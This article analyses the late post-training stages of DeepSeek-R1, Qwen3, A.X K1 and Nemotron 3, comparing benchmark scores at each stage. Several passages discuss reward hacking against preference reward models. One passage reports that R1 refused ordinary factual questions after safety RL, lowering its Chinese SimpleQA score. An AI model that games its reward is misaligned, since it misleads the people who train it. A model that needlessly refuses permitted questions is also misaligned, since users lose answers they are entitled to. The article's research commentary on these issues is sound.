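It's less clear that the Codeforces result shows reward hacking as DeepSeek defines it, where the model earns high scores for responses that people wouldn't prefer. The most direct test would have been to ask people whether the responses kept improving as the reward rose. Codeforces instead measures skill at competitive programming. A model trained for hundreds of steps to write agreeable answers could get worse at that through neglect, even if every gain in reward reflected a real gain in helpfulness. DeepSeek describes the run without saying whether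 it also included reasoning problems, which would have made neglect a less likely explanation.

Either explanation is a reason for DeepSeek to keep the stage short, but the remedies differ. A better reward model would allow longer training if the current one is the problem, while more reasoning problems in the mixture should help if the training includes too little reasoning. The published results don't show why 400 steps is the right number, since DeepSeek gives no scores for versions of R1 trained for 200 or 800 steps in this stage.

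### Which stage improved what?

These are DeepSeek's scores for the three checkpoints. LiveCodeBench contains recent competitive programming problems sorted by difficulty. The LiveCodeBench scores come from *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

| Benchmark | Dev2 (after reasoning RL) | Dev3 (after second SFT) | R1 (after final RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
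| Arena-Hard | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 30.4 | 33.2 | 34.4 |

Dev3 differed most from Dev2 on Aider-Polyglot, which tests program changes in a prescribed format. Its score rose by 19 points, as expected given that the second SFT set included program repair and project-oriented coding. Better competitive programming can't explain much of the gain, because Dev3 did slightly worse than Dev2 on medium LiveCodeBench problems and only a little better on hard ones.

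The second SFT, with its 178,000 examples of general conversation, raised R1's scores on the two judge benchmarks much less than the final RL stage, which included 400 steps of preference rewards. AlpacaEval rose by 6 points after the second SFT and by another 25.5 after the final RL stage, while Arena-Hard rose by 2 and then 17.

Those gains were measured over all 1,700 steps, because DeepSeek published no scores from step 1,300, just before the preference rewards were added. Most of the gain very probably came from the last 400 steps, though. The earlier round of reasoning RL had raised AlpacaEval only a little and had lowered Arena-Hard, so another 1,300 steps of much the same training are unlikely to have added 25 points to the first and 17 to the second. It is unclear how much of the gain reflects better answers, because V3 labelled the preference pairs using Arena-Hard's judging format.

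Human votes provide some evidence about the finished model. On Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 in the ranking that corrects for style, including length and formatting. R1's answers also weren't especially long, averaging 689 tokens on Arena-Hard. Both facts count against the idea that R1 scored well with judges merely by giving long, heavily formatted answers. They can't confirm the size of the improvement, because they don't show how Dev3 would have scored with the same voters.

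R1's IFEval score rose by about the same amount in each stage, 6 points and then 5. DeepSeek attributes R1's instruction following to including instruction data in both the last SFT and the last RL stage. That fits the scores, though the thinking about user needs or some other change may also have contributed. R1 still finished below the conventionally trained DeepSeek-V3 on IFEval, where V3 scored 86.1, but well ahead of it on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

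On AIME 2024, Dev3 scored 78.1 and Dev2 scored 74.0, even though Dev3 had no RL of its own and learned from reasoning examples that Dev2 had written. The filtering may explain this, since it kept only Dev2's correct solutions. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference is little more than one problem. The final RL stage added just 1.7 points, or about half a problem, despite spending 1,300 steps on reasoning. The Codeforces result was more favourable, with the rating rising from 1687 for Dev2 to 2029 for R1 over the two stages together.

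On hard LiveCodeBench problems, the cold-start model beat R1-Zero by 6 points and reasoning RL added 7 more, while the second SFT added 3 and the final RL stage added 1. DeepSeek concludes from the LiveCodeBench figures that every stage significantly improved performance on complex coding problems, which overstates the gains from the last two stages.

### Where R1 remained behind

R1 was still behind R1-Zero on some benchmarks. It scored 71.5 on GPQA Diamond, compared with R1-Zero's 75.8, and 78.8 on CNMO, compared with 88.1. The last two stages narrowed the gap on CNMO by about 5 points but barely changed the gap on GPQA Diamond.

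As with Dev2, the gap could come from making the reasoning readable or from R1-Zero's longer training, and DeepSeek's experiments don't separate the two. The preference rewards are a less likely cause, because Dev2 was already behind on both tests before DeepSeek introduced those rewards.

The scores in the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* also exaggerate how much R1's extra stages improved its mathematics. That version gave R1-Zero an AIME score of 71.0, almost 9 points behind R1's 79.8. The later version gives R1-Zero 77.9 and leaves R1's score unchanged, which reduces the lead to about 2 points. On GPQA, R1-Zero was already ahead of R1 in the first version, with 73.3.

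If DeepSeek's account is right, the final stage did lower R1's score on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. R1 scored 63.7 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.0, even though R1 did better than V3 on the English version. In the first version of the paper, DeepSeek attributed this mainly to R1 refusing certain questions after safety RL, and estimated that R1 would otherwise have scored over 70. A reward meant for harmful requests would then have lowered R1's score by more than 6 points on questions with ordinary factual answers. This differs from the Codeforces decline because R1 presumably still had the facts but had learned to refuse the questions.

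### What the training cost

DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for roughly 80 hours, and R1-Zero on the same number for about 198. Its accounts, which assume a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, come to this:

| Item | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

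R1's four stages took about 40% as much computing as R1-Zero's single stage, partly because R1-Zero's training had already done much of the exploration. R1's cold start used R1-Zero's solutions, so another developer couldn't reproduce R1 for $82,000 without a similar source of worked reasoning. These costs also exclude the base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts DeepSeek's earlier spending on that model at about $6 million, roughly 20 times the table's total.

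DeepSeek doesn't break down the 41,000 hours by stage, so the compute used for the 400 steps with preference rewards is unknown. They can only have been a small part of the total, since the same figure covers all of R1's reasoning RL. The largest gains on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard were therefore among the project's least compute-intensive. DeepSeek didn't extend this training because running it longer made the model worse at programming.

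## What did Qwen3's thinking-mode fusion and general RL change?

Alibaba's Qwen team trained the same model from one stage to the next, whereas DeepSeek restarted from the base model before R1's second round of SFT. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages, which makes it much easier to see what general alignment does to a model that already reasons well.

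The four stages were a cold start, reasoning RL, thinking-mode fusion and general RL. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B went through all of them, and Qwen distilled the six smaller models from these two.

### The first two stages

DeepSeek had to rework R1-Zero's untidy solutions for its cold start, while Qwen already had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B. Qwen first used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to remove questions whose answers are hard to check and questions that model could answer without a chain of thought. QwQ-32B then answered each remaining question several times.

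Qwen then discarded responses with wrong answers, heavy repetition, obvious guesswork, a summary that contradicted the reasoning, or inappropriate changes of language or style. It kept the cold start small to teach a way of reasoning and leave improving scores to RL.

Reasoning RL used GRPO on 3,995 problems. The Qwen team aimed for problems that were as hard as possible but still learnable for the cold-start model, since GRPO gets no training signal from a problem the model always fails. The 235B model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 training steps.

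### How fusion adds a second way to answer

After reasoning RL, the model had been trained only on responses with a long chain of thought before the answer. That's slow and expensive for a request such as alphabetizing a list of names. Previously, users who wanted both quick answers and deep reasoning had to switch between two Qwen models.

Thinking-mode fusion is a round of SFT that teaches the reasoning model to answer directly as well. It uses two kinds of examples.

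For the thinking examples, Qwen reused the cold-start questions, had the model from reasoning RL answer them, and kept the good responses. This was meant to stop the extra SFT from damaging the model's reasoning. A model already assigns high probability to its own solutions, so training on them should change it little, whereas another model's solutions would have pulled it towards that model's way of reasoning.

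The non-thinking examples added creative writing, role-play, question answering, instruction following and multilingual tasks, along with some mathematics and code. The Qwen team checked their quality against automatically generated checklists. It also raised the share of translation tasks to help with languages that have little training data. It didn't publish the size of the set or the ratio of thinking to non-thinking examples.

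### The switch

A user turns thinking on or off by adding /think or /no_think to a message, as in "Translate this menu into Spanish /no_think". Developers can also put either flag in the system message, which holds instructions for the whole conversation. Thinking is the default, so Qwen's training data included some thinking examples with no flag.

For longer conversations, the Qwen team inserted /think and /no_think flags at random into the user's messages and trained the model to follow the latest one. If a user writes /no_think in the first message and /think in the third, the model should think from the third message onwards.

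Thinking examples put the chain of thought between an opening and a closing tag, and non-thinking examples keep both tags with nothing between them. The two modes therefore share a format, and developers can turn thinking off more reliably than with the flag, which works only if the model has learned to follow it. They can start the response with the empty block, so the model continues from a point where the thinking section has already ended.

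### A thinking budget without training

Qwen3 also lets users limit the length of the chain of thought. When the model reaches the limit, the software stops it and inserts a sentence to the effect that time is short and the answer must be based on the thinking so far. The software then closes the thinking section, and the model writes its answer.

If a user caps the model's thinking at 4,000 tokens, it may have worked out only three of the four cases in a proof when it reaches the cap, and it then has to answer from an incomplete argument. The Qwen team says that none of the fusion examples taught the model to do this, and that the ability emerged from learning to answer both with a full chain of thought and with none. The 235B model's scores on four benchmarks in mathematics, code and science rose smoothly as the team raised the cap.

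That shows the budget works, but it's weaker evidence that fusion produced the ability. The most direct check would be to cut off the reasoning-RL model's thinking in the same way and compare it with the fused model, but Qwen doesn't report that result.

### What general RL rewards

The last stage is RL on more than 20 kinds of task, each with its own scoring criteria. Qwen lists five abilities that it wanted to improve:

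- **Instruction following** covers requirements on content, length, format and structured output.
- **Format following** includes obeying the /think and /no_think flags and using the thinking tags correctly.
- **Preference alignment** means being more helpful, engaging and natural in answers to open-ended questions.
- **Agent ability** means calling tools correctly. The model works through whole multi-turn tasks during training, with feedback from real environments.
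- **Specialised scenarios** include answering from retrieved documents, where Qwen rewards accurate answers in order to reduce made-up ones.

Refusing harmful requests is not on the list.

Three kinds of reward cover these tasks. The prompts below are invented for illustration.

| Reward | Example prompt | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | "Summarise this article in exactly three bullet points. /no_think" | A program counts the bullet points and checks that the thinking section is empty. |
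| Judge with a reference answer | "Which treaty ended the Thirty Years' War?" | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores the response against the reference "the Peace of Westphalia". |
| Preference reward model | "Write a toast for my sister's wedding. She's a marine biologist." | A model trained on human preference data gives the toast a score. |

The judge covers cases where a rule would be too rigid. For example, a response that names the treaties signed at Münster and Osnabrück in 1648 is correct, but a program searching for "Westphalia" would reject it. The preference reward model is the kind of reward that DeepSeek found dangerous to train on for long. Qwen says well-designed rules prevent reward hacking, but it doesn't report how much of general RL relied on the preference model, how many steps the stage took, or whether hacking occurred.

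### What changed at each stage

These are Qwen's scores for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. The tests marked with an asterisk are its own in-house benchmarks, which outsiders can't check.

| Benchmark | After reasoning RL | After fusion | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| CounterFactQA* | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| LengthCtrl* | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
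| ToolUse* | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| BFCL v3 (tool calling) | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

CounterFactQA contains questions with a false premise, such as when Marie Curie won the Nobel Peace Prize. A good response points out that she never won it. LengthCtrl measures how close a piece of creative writing comes to the requested length.

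After fusion, the model scored 8 points higher on LengthCtrl and almost 11 points higher on CounterFactQA in thinking mode. These gains are a little surprising because the thinking examples contained little that would teach a model to write a 300-word story or challenge a false premise. The examples came from the cold-start questions, which covered mathematics, code, logic and science, and Qwen had removed requests for general text.

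Most of this improvement probably came from the non-thinking examples. If so, what the model learned by answering directly carried over to answers that follow a chain of thought. Qwen doesn't describe anything like DeepSeek's artificial chains of thought for everyday requests, but its model still improved on those requests. The two developers' results don't show whether DeepSeek's approach would have improved Qwen's model more.

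General RL then raised IFEval and Arena-Hard by more than fusion had, and it made mode switching much more reliable. ThinkFollow, another in-house test, measures whether the model obeys the right flag when flags are inserted at random into long conversations. The score rose from 88.7 after fusion to 98.9 after general RL, which cut the failure rate by about a factor of ten. That fits the training, since general RL rewarded obeying the flags, among other things, and a program can check this exactly.

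The tool-use results are more doubtful. Over the two stages, the model gained 22 points on Qwen's own ToolUse test but only 1.3 on BFCL v3, a public test of tool calling. The tests measure somewhat different things, since ToolUse gives credit for recognising intent and for formatting calls and filling in parameters correctly. But a gap this wide suggests that ToolUse may resemble the training tasks. CounterFactQA and LengthCtrl, also in-house tests, could have the same problem. IFEval and Arena-Hard are better evidence because other developers use them.

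### How much reasoning did Qwen3 lose?

AIME scores fell by 2.4 points over the two stages and LiveCodeBench scores by 2.7. The Qwen team conjectures that training on a broader range of general tasks may have weakened the model's specialised ability to solve complex problems, and says it accepted this trade-off to make the model more versatile.

The AIME score fell by 2.4 points across both stages, equivalent to less than one of the 30 problems. Qwen averaged 64 attempts at each problem, so chance variation between attempts gives each score a standard error of at most about 0.9 points. The full drop is probably more than chance, at least for these 30 problems, but the 0.5 points lost during general RL could easily be chance. Most of the measured loss in mathematics came during fusion, despite the self-generated examples meant to prevent it.

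The 235B model may not have lost anything. *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives its AIME score as 85.1 at the end of reasoning RL and 85.7 for the finished model. The two scores come from different parts of the report and perhaps from slightly different test settings, so they can't prove that larger models avoid the loss. Still, they make it risky to assume that general alignment normally causes a loss like the one in Qwen3-32B.

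The Qwen team's conjecture is reasonable, but the team didn't test it. A test would repeat fusion and general RL with more mathematics and code in the mixture and check whether the loss disappeared. The five abilities listed for Qwen3's general RL don't include mathematics or competitive programming, whereas DeepSeek kept reasoning problems in R1's final RL stage and its AIME score rose slightly. These differences are too small to show much about what reasoning problems contribute.

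The trade-off looks favourable for most users. Qwen3-32B gained 12 points on IFEval and 7 on Arena-Hard, and its GPQA score hardly changed.

### When does thinking help?

Qwen also tested the finished Qwen3-32B in both modes:

| Benchmark | Thinking | Non-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.7 | 31.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.4 | 54.6 |
| IFEval | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 93.8 | 92.8 |
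| ToolUse* | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| LengthCtrl* | 73.5 | 87.3 |

Thinking greatly improves performance on competition mathematics and programming, but it adds only one point on Arena-Hard and makes the model considerably worse at writing to a given length. It also lowers scores on RULER, a test of finding information in very long texts, from 93.7 to 91.0. The Qwen team suggests that the chain of thought may interfere with retrieval on this test.

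A company that wants thousands of support messages labelled or rewritten therefore has little reason to pay for thinking. It may also prefer a model that was never trained to think. Three months after releasing Qwen3, Alibaba switched to training separate thinking and non-thinking models.

### Why Qwen separated the modes

Alibaba announced on X on 21 July 2025 that it was dropping hybrid reasoning, according to ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning* (2025). In a statement reproduced by Nebius (2025), a cloud company that hosts the models, the Qwen team wrote that after talking to its community it would train Instruct and Thinking models separately "so we can get the best quality possible". Each of the new 235B models has a single mode, and only the Thinking model thinks before answering.

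Junyang Lin, formerly Qwen's technical lead, writes in the essay *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* that the team originally wanted a model that would decide for itself how much thinking a request needed, not just a switch between modes. Lin says the main difficulty was the data. Developers reward instruct models for being brief, direct, quick and strict about format, but they reward thinking models for spending more tokens on hard problems and trying alternative approaches.

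Lin argues that carelessly mixing thinking and direct answering makes the thinking bloated and indecisive and the direct answers less crisp and more expensive. He admits that Qwen "did not get everything right" in balancing the merger against the quality and diversity of its data. He also says many commercial customers wanted cheap, predictable instruct behaviour for bulk work and gained nothing obvious from a merged model.

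Qwen's published scores for the hybrid don't show the damage that Lin describes. They couldn't show much of it, because Qwen tested no model that had skipped fusion and gone straight to general RL. The July models offer a rough substitute. Qwen's model card for the 30B Instruct model compares it with the hybrid of the same size in non-thinking mode:

| Benchmark | Hybrid 30B, non-thinking | Separate 30B Instruct |
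|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 69.1 | 78.4 |
| GPQA | 54.8 | 70.4 |
| SuperGPQA | 42.2 | 53.4 |

On GPQA, the separate 30B model even beat the 235B hybrid's non-thinking score of 62.9. These are large gains, but separating the modes is only one possible cause. Hariri and colleagues warn that two checkpoints compared in this way can differ in several respects at once. The original 30B hybrid was one of the distilled models, and Qwen had three more months to improve its data. Qwen also claims that the new 235B Instruct model has much broader knowledge of obscure facts, which removing a thinking mode wouldn't supply. The new models may also do some of their reasoning in the visible answer, since a model without a thinking section can still work through a problem step by step.

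The same uncertainty applies to the Thinking models. Qwen says that the new 235B version thinks for longer, so any improvement could come from the extra tokens. Longer thinking also didn't help with everything. In *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, Willison (2025) had the new 30B model draw a pelican riding a bicycle, his usual informal test. He was surprised that it did worse than the non-thinking version, even though it planned each part of the drawing carefully.

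### The hybrid returns

In February 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.5, which put both modes back in one model. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* (2026) describes three settings in the company's chat service. "Thinking" is for hard problems, "Fast" answers immediately, and "Auto" adapts the amount of thinking to the request. "Auto" is close to what Lin says the team wanted at the start of 2025. The small open-weight versions also have both modes. According to Qwen, thinking mode is on by default in the 9B model and off by default in the 2B model.

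Alibaba doesn't explain why it returned to merging the modes. It attributes Qwen3.5's post-training improvement over Qwen3 mainly to using far more RL tasks and environments and making them much harder. This fits Lin's view that the data made the modes hard to combine and that better data could solve the problem. It also weakens the case that fusion itself held Qwen3 back, but without a separate Qwen3.5 Instruct model for comparison, nobody outside Alibaba can tell whether merging the modes still hurts performance.

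Alibaba has since moved further from a simple switch that turns thinking on or off. Qwen4-Max, previewed in November 2026, reasons by default and has an adjustable effort setting, according to Mynavi News' *Alibaba、次世代AI「Qwen4-Max」をプレビュー公開* (2026). The full model isn't open-weight, but The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba promised smaller versions soon.

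### A.X K1 merges two finished models

The South Korean company SK Telecom tried a different way of combining the modes in A.X K1, an open-weight model with 519 billion parameters. Cheon, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026) call the recipe Think-Fusion in *A.X K1 Technical Report*. The ratio of thinking to non-thinking data strongly affects how well users can control the result, and they wanted to avoid training the model repeatedly to find the right ratio.

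SK Telecom first fine-tuned two copies of the same pre-trained model, one on 4.6 million examples with reasoning and the other on 2.9 million direct answers. It then averaged their parameters:

merged = 0.8 × reasoning model + 0.2 × instruct model

A parameter that is 0.50 in the reasoning model and 0.10 in the instruct model becomes 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.42. The team gave the reasoning model most of the weight to preserve its ability to solve complex problems.

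The merged model worked reasonably well but had mode confusion. It could write long thoughts when asked for a direct answer, or open a thinking section and never close it. SK Telecom therefore trained it further on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one with reasoning and one without.

Without the pairing, a model can use the topic as its cue to think. If difficult mathematics usually comes with thinking and creative writing never does, the model may learn to think about mathematics regardless of the flag. When the same question appears both with and without thinking, only the flag predicts which response should follow. Qwen's fusion data drew its thinking examples from a narrower range of subjects, which made this shortcut easier to learn and may be one reason Qwen3-32B still ignored about one flag in nine after fusion.

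A final round of RL on instruction-following prompts also used each prompt in both modes. A correct response earned 1 point and a wrong one earned −1, and either lost a point for misusing the thinking tags.

SK Telecom reports that the paired examples significantly reduced format errors, but it gives no error rates before or after. A.X K1 also had no reasoning RL before the merger, so its results can't show whether averaging parameters would preserve reasoning learned through RL, which was Qwen's hardest problem.

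The finished model's scores do suggest that non-thinking mode paid a price. SK Telecom compared A.X K1 with two other hybrids, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Each cell gives the score with thinking, then without:

| Benchmark | A.X K1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU-Redux (Korean knowledge) | 77.9 → 68.3 | 75.9 → 75.9 | 78.2 → 73.4 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 87.2 → 79.9 | 86.0 → 87.8 | 83.5 → 89.0 |
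| IFEval | 80.4 → 78.6 | 84.4 → 82.7 | 86.1 → 87.2 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 64.7 → 44.3 | 41.5 → 37.8 | 43.4 → 36.7 |

A.X K1 roughly matches the other two on Korean knowledge and programming with thinking, but falls behind both without it. SK Telecom attributes the weaker programming scores to its limited computing budget. That may be right, since a chain of thought can make up for some of what a model missed in pre-training. But weighting the average four to one towards the reasoning model could have had the same effect, and SK Telecom published no scores for other weightings that would separate the two explanations.

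## How does a closing stage of preference training work in Nemotron 3 and Rufus-Air?

DeepSeek gave R1 only 400 steps of preference training and mixed them with reasoning problems, because a longer run had made the model worse at programming. NVIDIA and Amazon ran preference training as a separate stage, which both call RLHF, after long rounds of RL on tasks with verifiable rewards. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) explains in more detail how to score responses when there is no right answer. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's version and gives scores from just before and just after the stage.

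### Where RLHF comes in Nemotron 3 Nano

Nemotron 3 Nano has 31.6 billion parameters and uses about 3.2 billion of them per token. NVIDIA first fine-tuned it on more than 18 million examples, then ran RL with verifiable rewards simultaneously on mathematics, programming, science questions, instruction following, structured output, long documents and tool use. RLHF came next, followed by a second round of RL with verifiable rewards.

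RLHF was not the last stage for Nano, since the second round came after it. NVIDIA had found that RL on a single kind of task often did lasting damage to other benchmarks, and RLHF on its own is also training on a single kind of task. The second round may have been meant to offset such damage. Nano's final scores can't be credited to RLHF, because the second round could have undone some of its effects or added further gains.

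Parts of the recipe come from Llama-Nemotron, a family of reasoning models that NVIDIA released earlier in 2025. Its training also finished with a short stage for instruction following and human preferences. Nano's instruction-following tasks build on Llama-Nemotron's IFEval-style tasks. Nano also uses the same curriculum, which starts with problems the model usually solves and gradually moves to ones it usually fails. When NVIDIA compared this with picking problems at random, the random order biased training towards easy tasks, and the model didn't learn the harder ones well.

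### Training the reward model

The reward in Nano's RLHF stage comes from a generative reward model, which writes out an assessment before it gives scores. A conventional reward model outputs only a score for each response, and is trained with the Bradley–Terry method so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people prefer. NVIDIA chose a generative model because other researchers had found that such models generalise better and are less prone to reward hacking.

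NVIDIA started from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, one of the thinking-only models that Alibaba released in July 2025, which is about seven times Nano's size. The reward model reads the conversation so far, the user's latest request and two candidate responses. It works through the strengths and weaknesses of each, then gives three numbers:

- a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for the first response
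- a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for the second response
- a ranking from 1, meaning the first is far better, to 6, meaning the second is far better

NVIDIA trained it with GRPO, using this reward:

reward = −10·F − |h₁ − h₁\*| − |h₂ − h₂\*| − |r − r\*|

Here h₁ and h₂ are the model's helpfulness scores, r is its ranking score, the starred versions are the reference values in the training data, and F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference values are 4 and 2 for helpfulness and 2 for the ranking. If the model predicts 5, 2 and 1, it is off by one point on the first helpfulness score and one on the ranking, so its reward is −2. Breaking the format lowers the reward by another 10 points, nearly as much as the 13-point penalty for getting all three numbers as wrong as possible.

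This is much like reasoning RL, with preference labels as the correct answers. Scores close to the labels earn more credit than scores far from them, whereas a mathematics answer is either right or wrong. As in reasoning RL, the reward depends only on the final answer, here the scores, so a confused assessment with the right scores still earns the full reward.

The training data combined HelpSteer3, an open collection of human preferences, with a subset of votes from Chatbot Arena and some synthetic safety examples. NVIDIA included every pair of responses in both orders so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour whichever came first. As training went on, the reward model improved steadily on two public tests of reward models, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and on NVIDIA's own validation set.

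The safety examples come in two types. For a harmful request, the preferred response is safe and the rejected one isn't. For a harmless request, the preferred response answers the question and the rejected one needlessly refuses. The second type is meant to reduce needless refusals, a problem that DeepSeek suspected in R1.

### Sixteen comparisons instead of 120

GRPO needs one reward for each response in a group, but the reward model compares only two responses at a time. Nano generates 16 responses to each prompt, which form 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. With 128 prompts per training step, comparing every pair would take 15,360 comparisons, each requiring a written assessment from a 235-billion-parameter model.

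NVIDIA arranges the responses in a circle instead. The reward model compares the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on, then the sixteenth with the first. That makes 16 comparisons per prompt, or 2,048 per step. Each response appears in two comparisons, once first and once second, which evens out any bias towards either position. A response's base reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores.

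The ranking matters only when the two helpfulness scores are equal. In that case NVIDIA adds 3.5 minus the ranking to the first response's score and subtracts the same amount from the second's. Here is an invented example with four responses:

| Comparison | Helpfulness scores | Ranking | Scores after any tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 and 3 | 3 | A 4, B 3 |
| B and C | 3 and 3 | 4 | B 2.5, C 3.5 |
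| C and D | 4 and 2 | 2 | C 4, D 2 |
| D and A | 2 and 5 | 6 | D 2, A 5 |

The base rewards are therefore 4.5 for A, 2.75 for B, 3.75 for C and 2 for D.

The ranking scale has no middle value, so the tie-break always leaves tied responses at least one point apart. In the example, the reward model rated B and C equally helpful, but the tie-break put them as far apart as a 3 and a 4.

One drawback of the circle is that the reward model never compares A with C directly, so their order depends on how each scored against its neighbours. A mediocre answer may well score higher beside a terrible one than beside an excellent one, so a 4 may not always mean the same thing. With only two comparisons per response, these differences have little chance to average out. NVIDIA doesn't compare rewards from the circle with rewards from all 120 pairs, so it's hard to say how much accuracy the shortcut loses.

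### Why the chain of thought grew

When NVIDIA trained Nano on the base reward alone, the model's responses quickly became longer. Most of the growth was in the chain of thought, which isn't part of the reward model's input. NVIDIA argues that this wasn't reward hacking, since padding the chain of thought can't raise the score. It compares the growth to that of DeepSeek's reasoning models, which learned to reason for longer because doing so led to better results.

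That makes sense because GRPO reinforces the chain of thought along with the answer, and the base reward doesn't penalize length. A competition problem may need thousands of reasoning tokens, but most prompts in preference data are everyday requests, and users would pay for extra reasoning that hardly improves the reply.

NVIDIA's remedy, Group Relative Length Control, compares each chain of thought with the others in its group:

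w = 1 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

In each group, the shortest chain of thought gets w = 1 and the longest gets w = 0. NVIDIA subtracts the group's average w from each value so that the adjustments sum to zero, then multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the reward. It adjusts the reward for the length of the final answer in the same way.

Suppose the chains of thought for A, B, C and D above have 2,000, 500, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens. Ignoring the answers' length, the adjustment works out like this:

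| Response | Base reward | w | Adjustment | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 4.25 |
| B | 2.75 | 1 | +0.25 | 3.00 |
| C | 3.75 | 0.67 | +0.08 | 3.83 |
| D | 2 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 1.92 |

The response with the longest thinking can still score highest, because the adjustment moves the longest and shortest only half a point closer together. It mostly affects the ranking of responses of similar quality.

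NVIDIA also adds a bonus of 0.5 for the shortest chain of thought in the group and another 0.5 for the shortest answer. A response can get either bonus only if its base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile. Without that condition, a model could earn the bonus with a short, useless reply. B is the shortest here but gets no bonus because its answer was one of the weaker ones.

NVIDIA measures length relative to the group to avoid penalising long responses to prompts that need them. If every response to a hard question needs 5,000 tokens of thought, none is penalised. But the formula ignores the size of the differences in length. A group whose chains of thought range from 500 to 520 tokens gets the same half-point spread as one ranging from 500 to 5,000, so training partly rewards differences that no user would notice.

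According to NVIDIA, verbosity fell by 30% during the training without any loss of accuracy. NVIDIA's results table covers only the finished Nano model, which scores 67.7 on Arena-Hard v2. This benchmark has separate sets of hard prompts and creative writing tasks, and its scores aren't comparable with those of the original Arena-Hard. Two other open models of similar size, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 and gpt-oss-20b, score 57.8 and 48.6. Nano's lead over the Qwen model comes entirely from hard prompts, where it scores 72.1 against 49.6. Nano is slightly behind in creative writing, with 63.2 against 66.0, although one might expect RLHF to matter most there because verifiable rewards have least to offer.

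### Can preference training stop invented tool calls?

NVIDIA also tried a different kind of preference training on Nano, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't use a reward model during training. The developer collects pairs of responses, labels one of each pair as preferred, and trains the model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the other.

The aim was to stop the model from calling tools it hasn't been given. A reasoning model that has learned to run Python or search the web may try to do so even when its instructions list no tools, and NVIDIA counts any such attempt as a hallucination.

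To build the pairs, NVIDIA had the model write 32 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 multiple-choice science questions. Some pairs preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one, with or without tools available. Others rejected any solution that called a tool when none was available. This produced about 50,000 training samples, though NVIDIA used only 50 training steps of 128 samples each, or 6,400 in all. The results were as follows:

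| Test, without tools | Accuracy | Invented tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.9% → 84.6% | 1.25% → 0% |
| GPQA | 65.2% → 69.2% | 8.33% → 0.7% |

That's a large effect for so little training. On AIME, the invented tool calls affected 1.25% of attempts while accuracy rose by 3.7 points, so removing them can explain at most about a third of the gain. The most likely explanation for the rest is that many of the preference pairs also rewarded correct answers.

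NVIDIA's online *Stage 2* page for Nano could mislead readers about this experiment in two ways. It puts the fall from 8.33% to 0.7% in the same table as the AIME accuracy, but an appendix to the technical report shows that the figure belongs to GPQA. It also lists DPO as one of three components of Nano's RL pipeline, but the appendix says the released model doesn't rely on DPO because RL had already achieved comparable performance. The appendix describes the DPO run as a light adjustment after SFT, so the experiment is evidence about correcting a fine-tuned model, not about repairing one after reasoning RL.

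### What do Super's written principles add?

Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters, about four times as many as Nano. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists three RL stages: verifiable tasks in 21 environments, software engineering, and finally RLHF. After RLHF, NVIDIA trained only a small component that speeds up text generation and froze everything else, so RLHF is the last stage that changes how Super behaves.

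The reward model again started from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, and its training data included some newer human preferences. The main change is that it now follows written principles, which NVIDIA says let it guide Super's behaviour in areas such as safety and identity.

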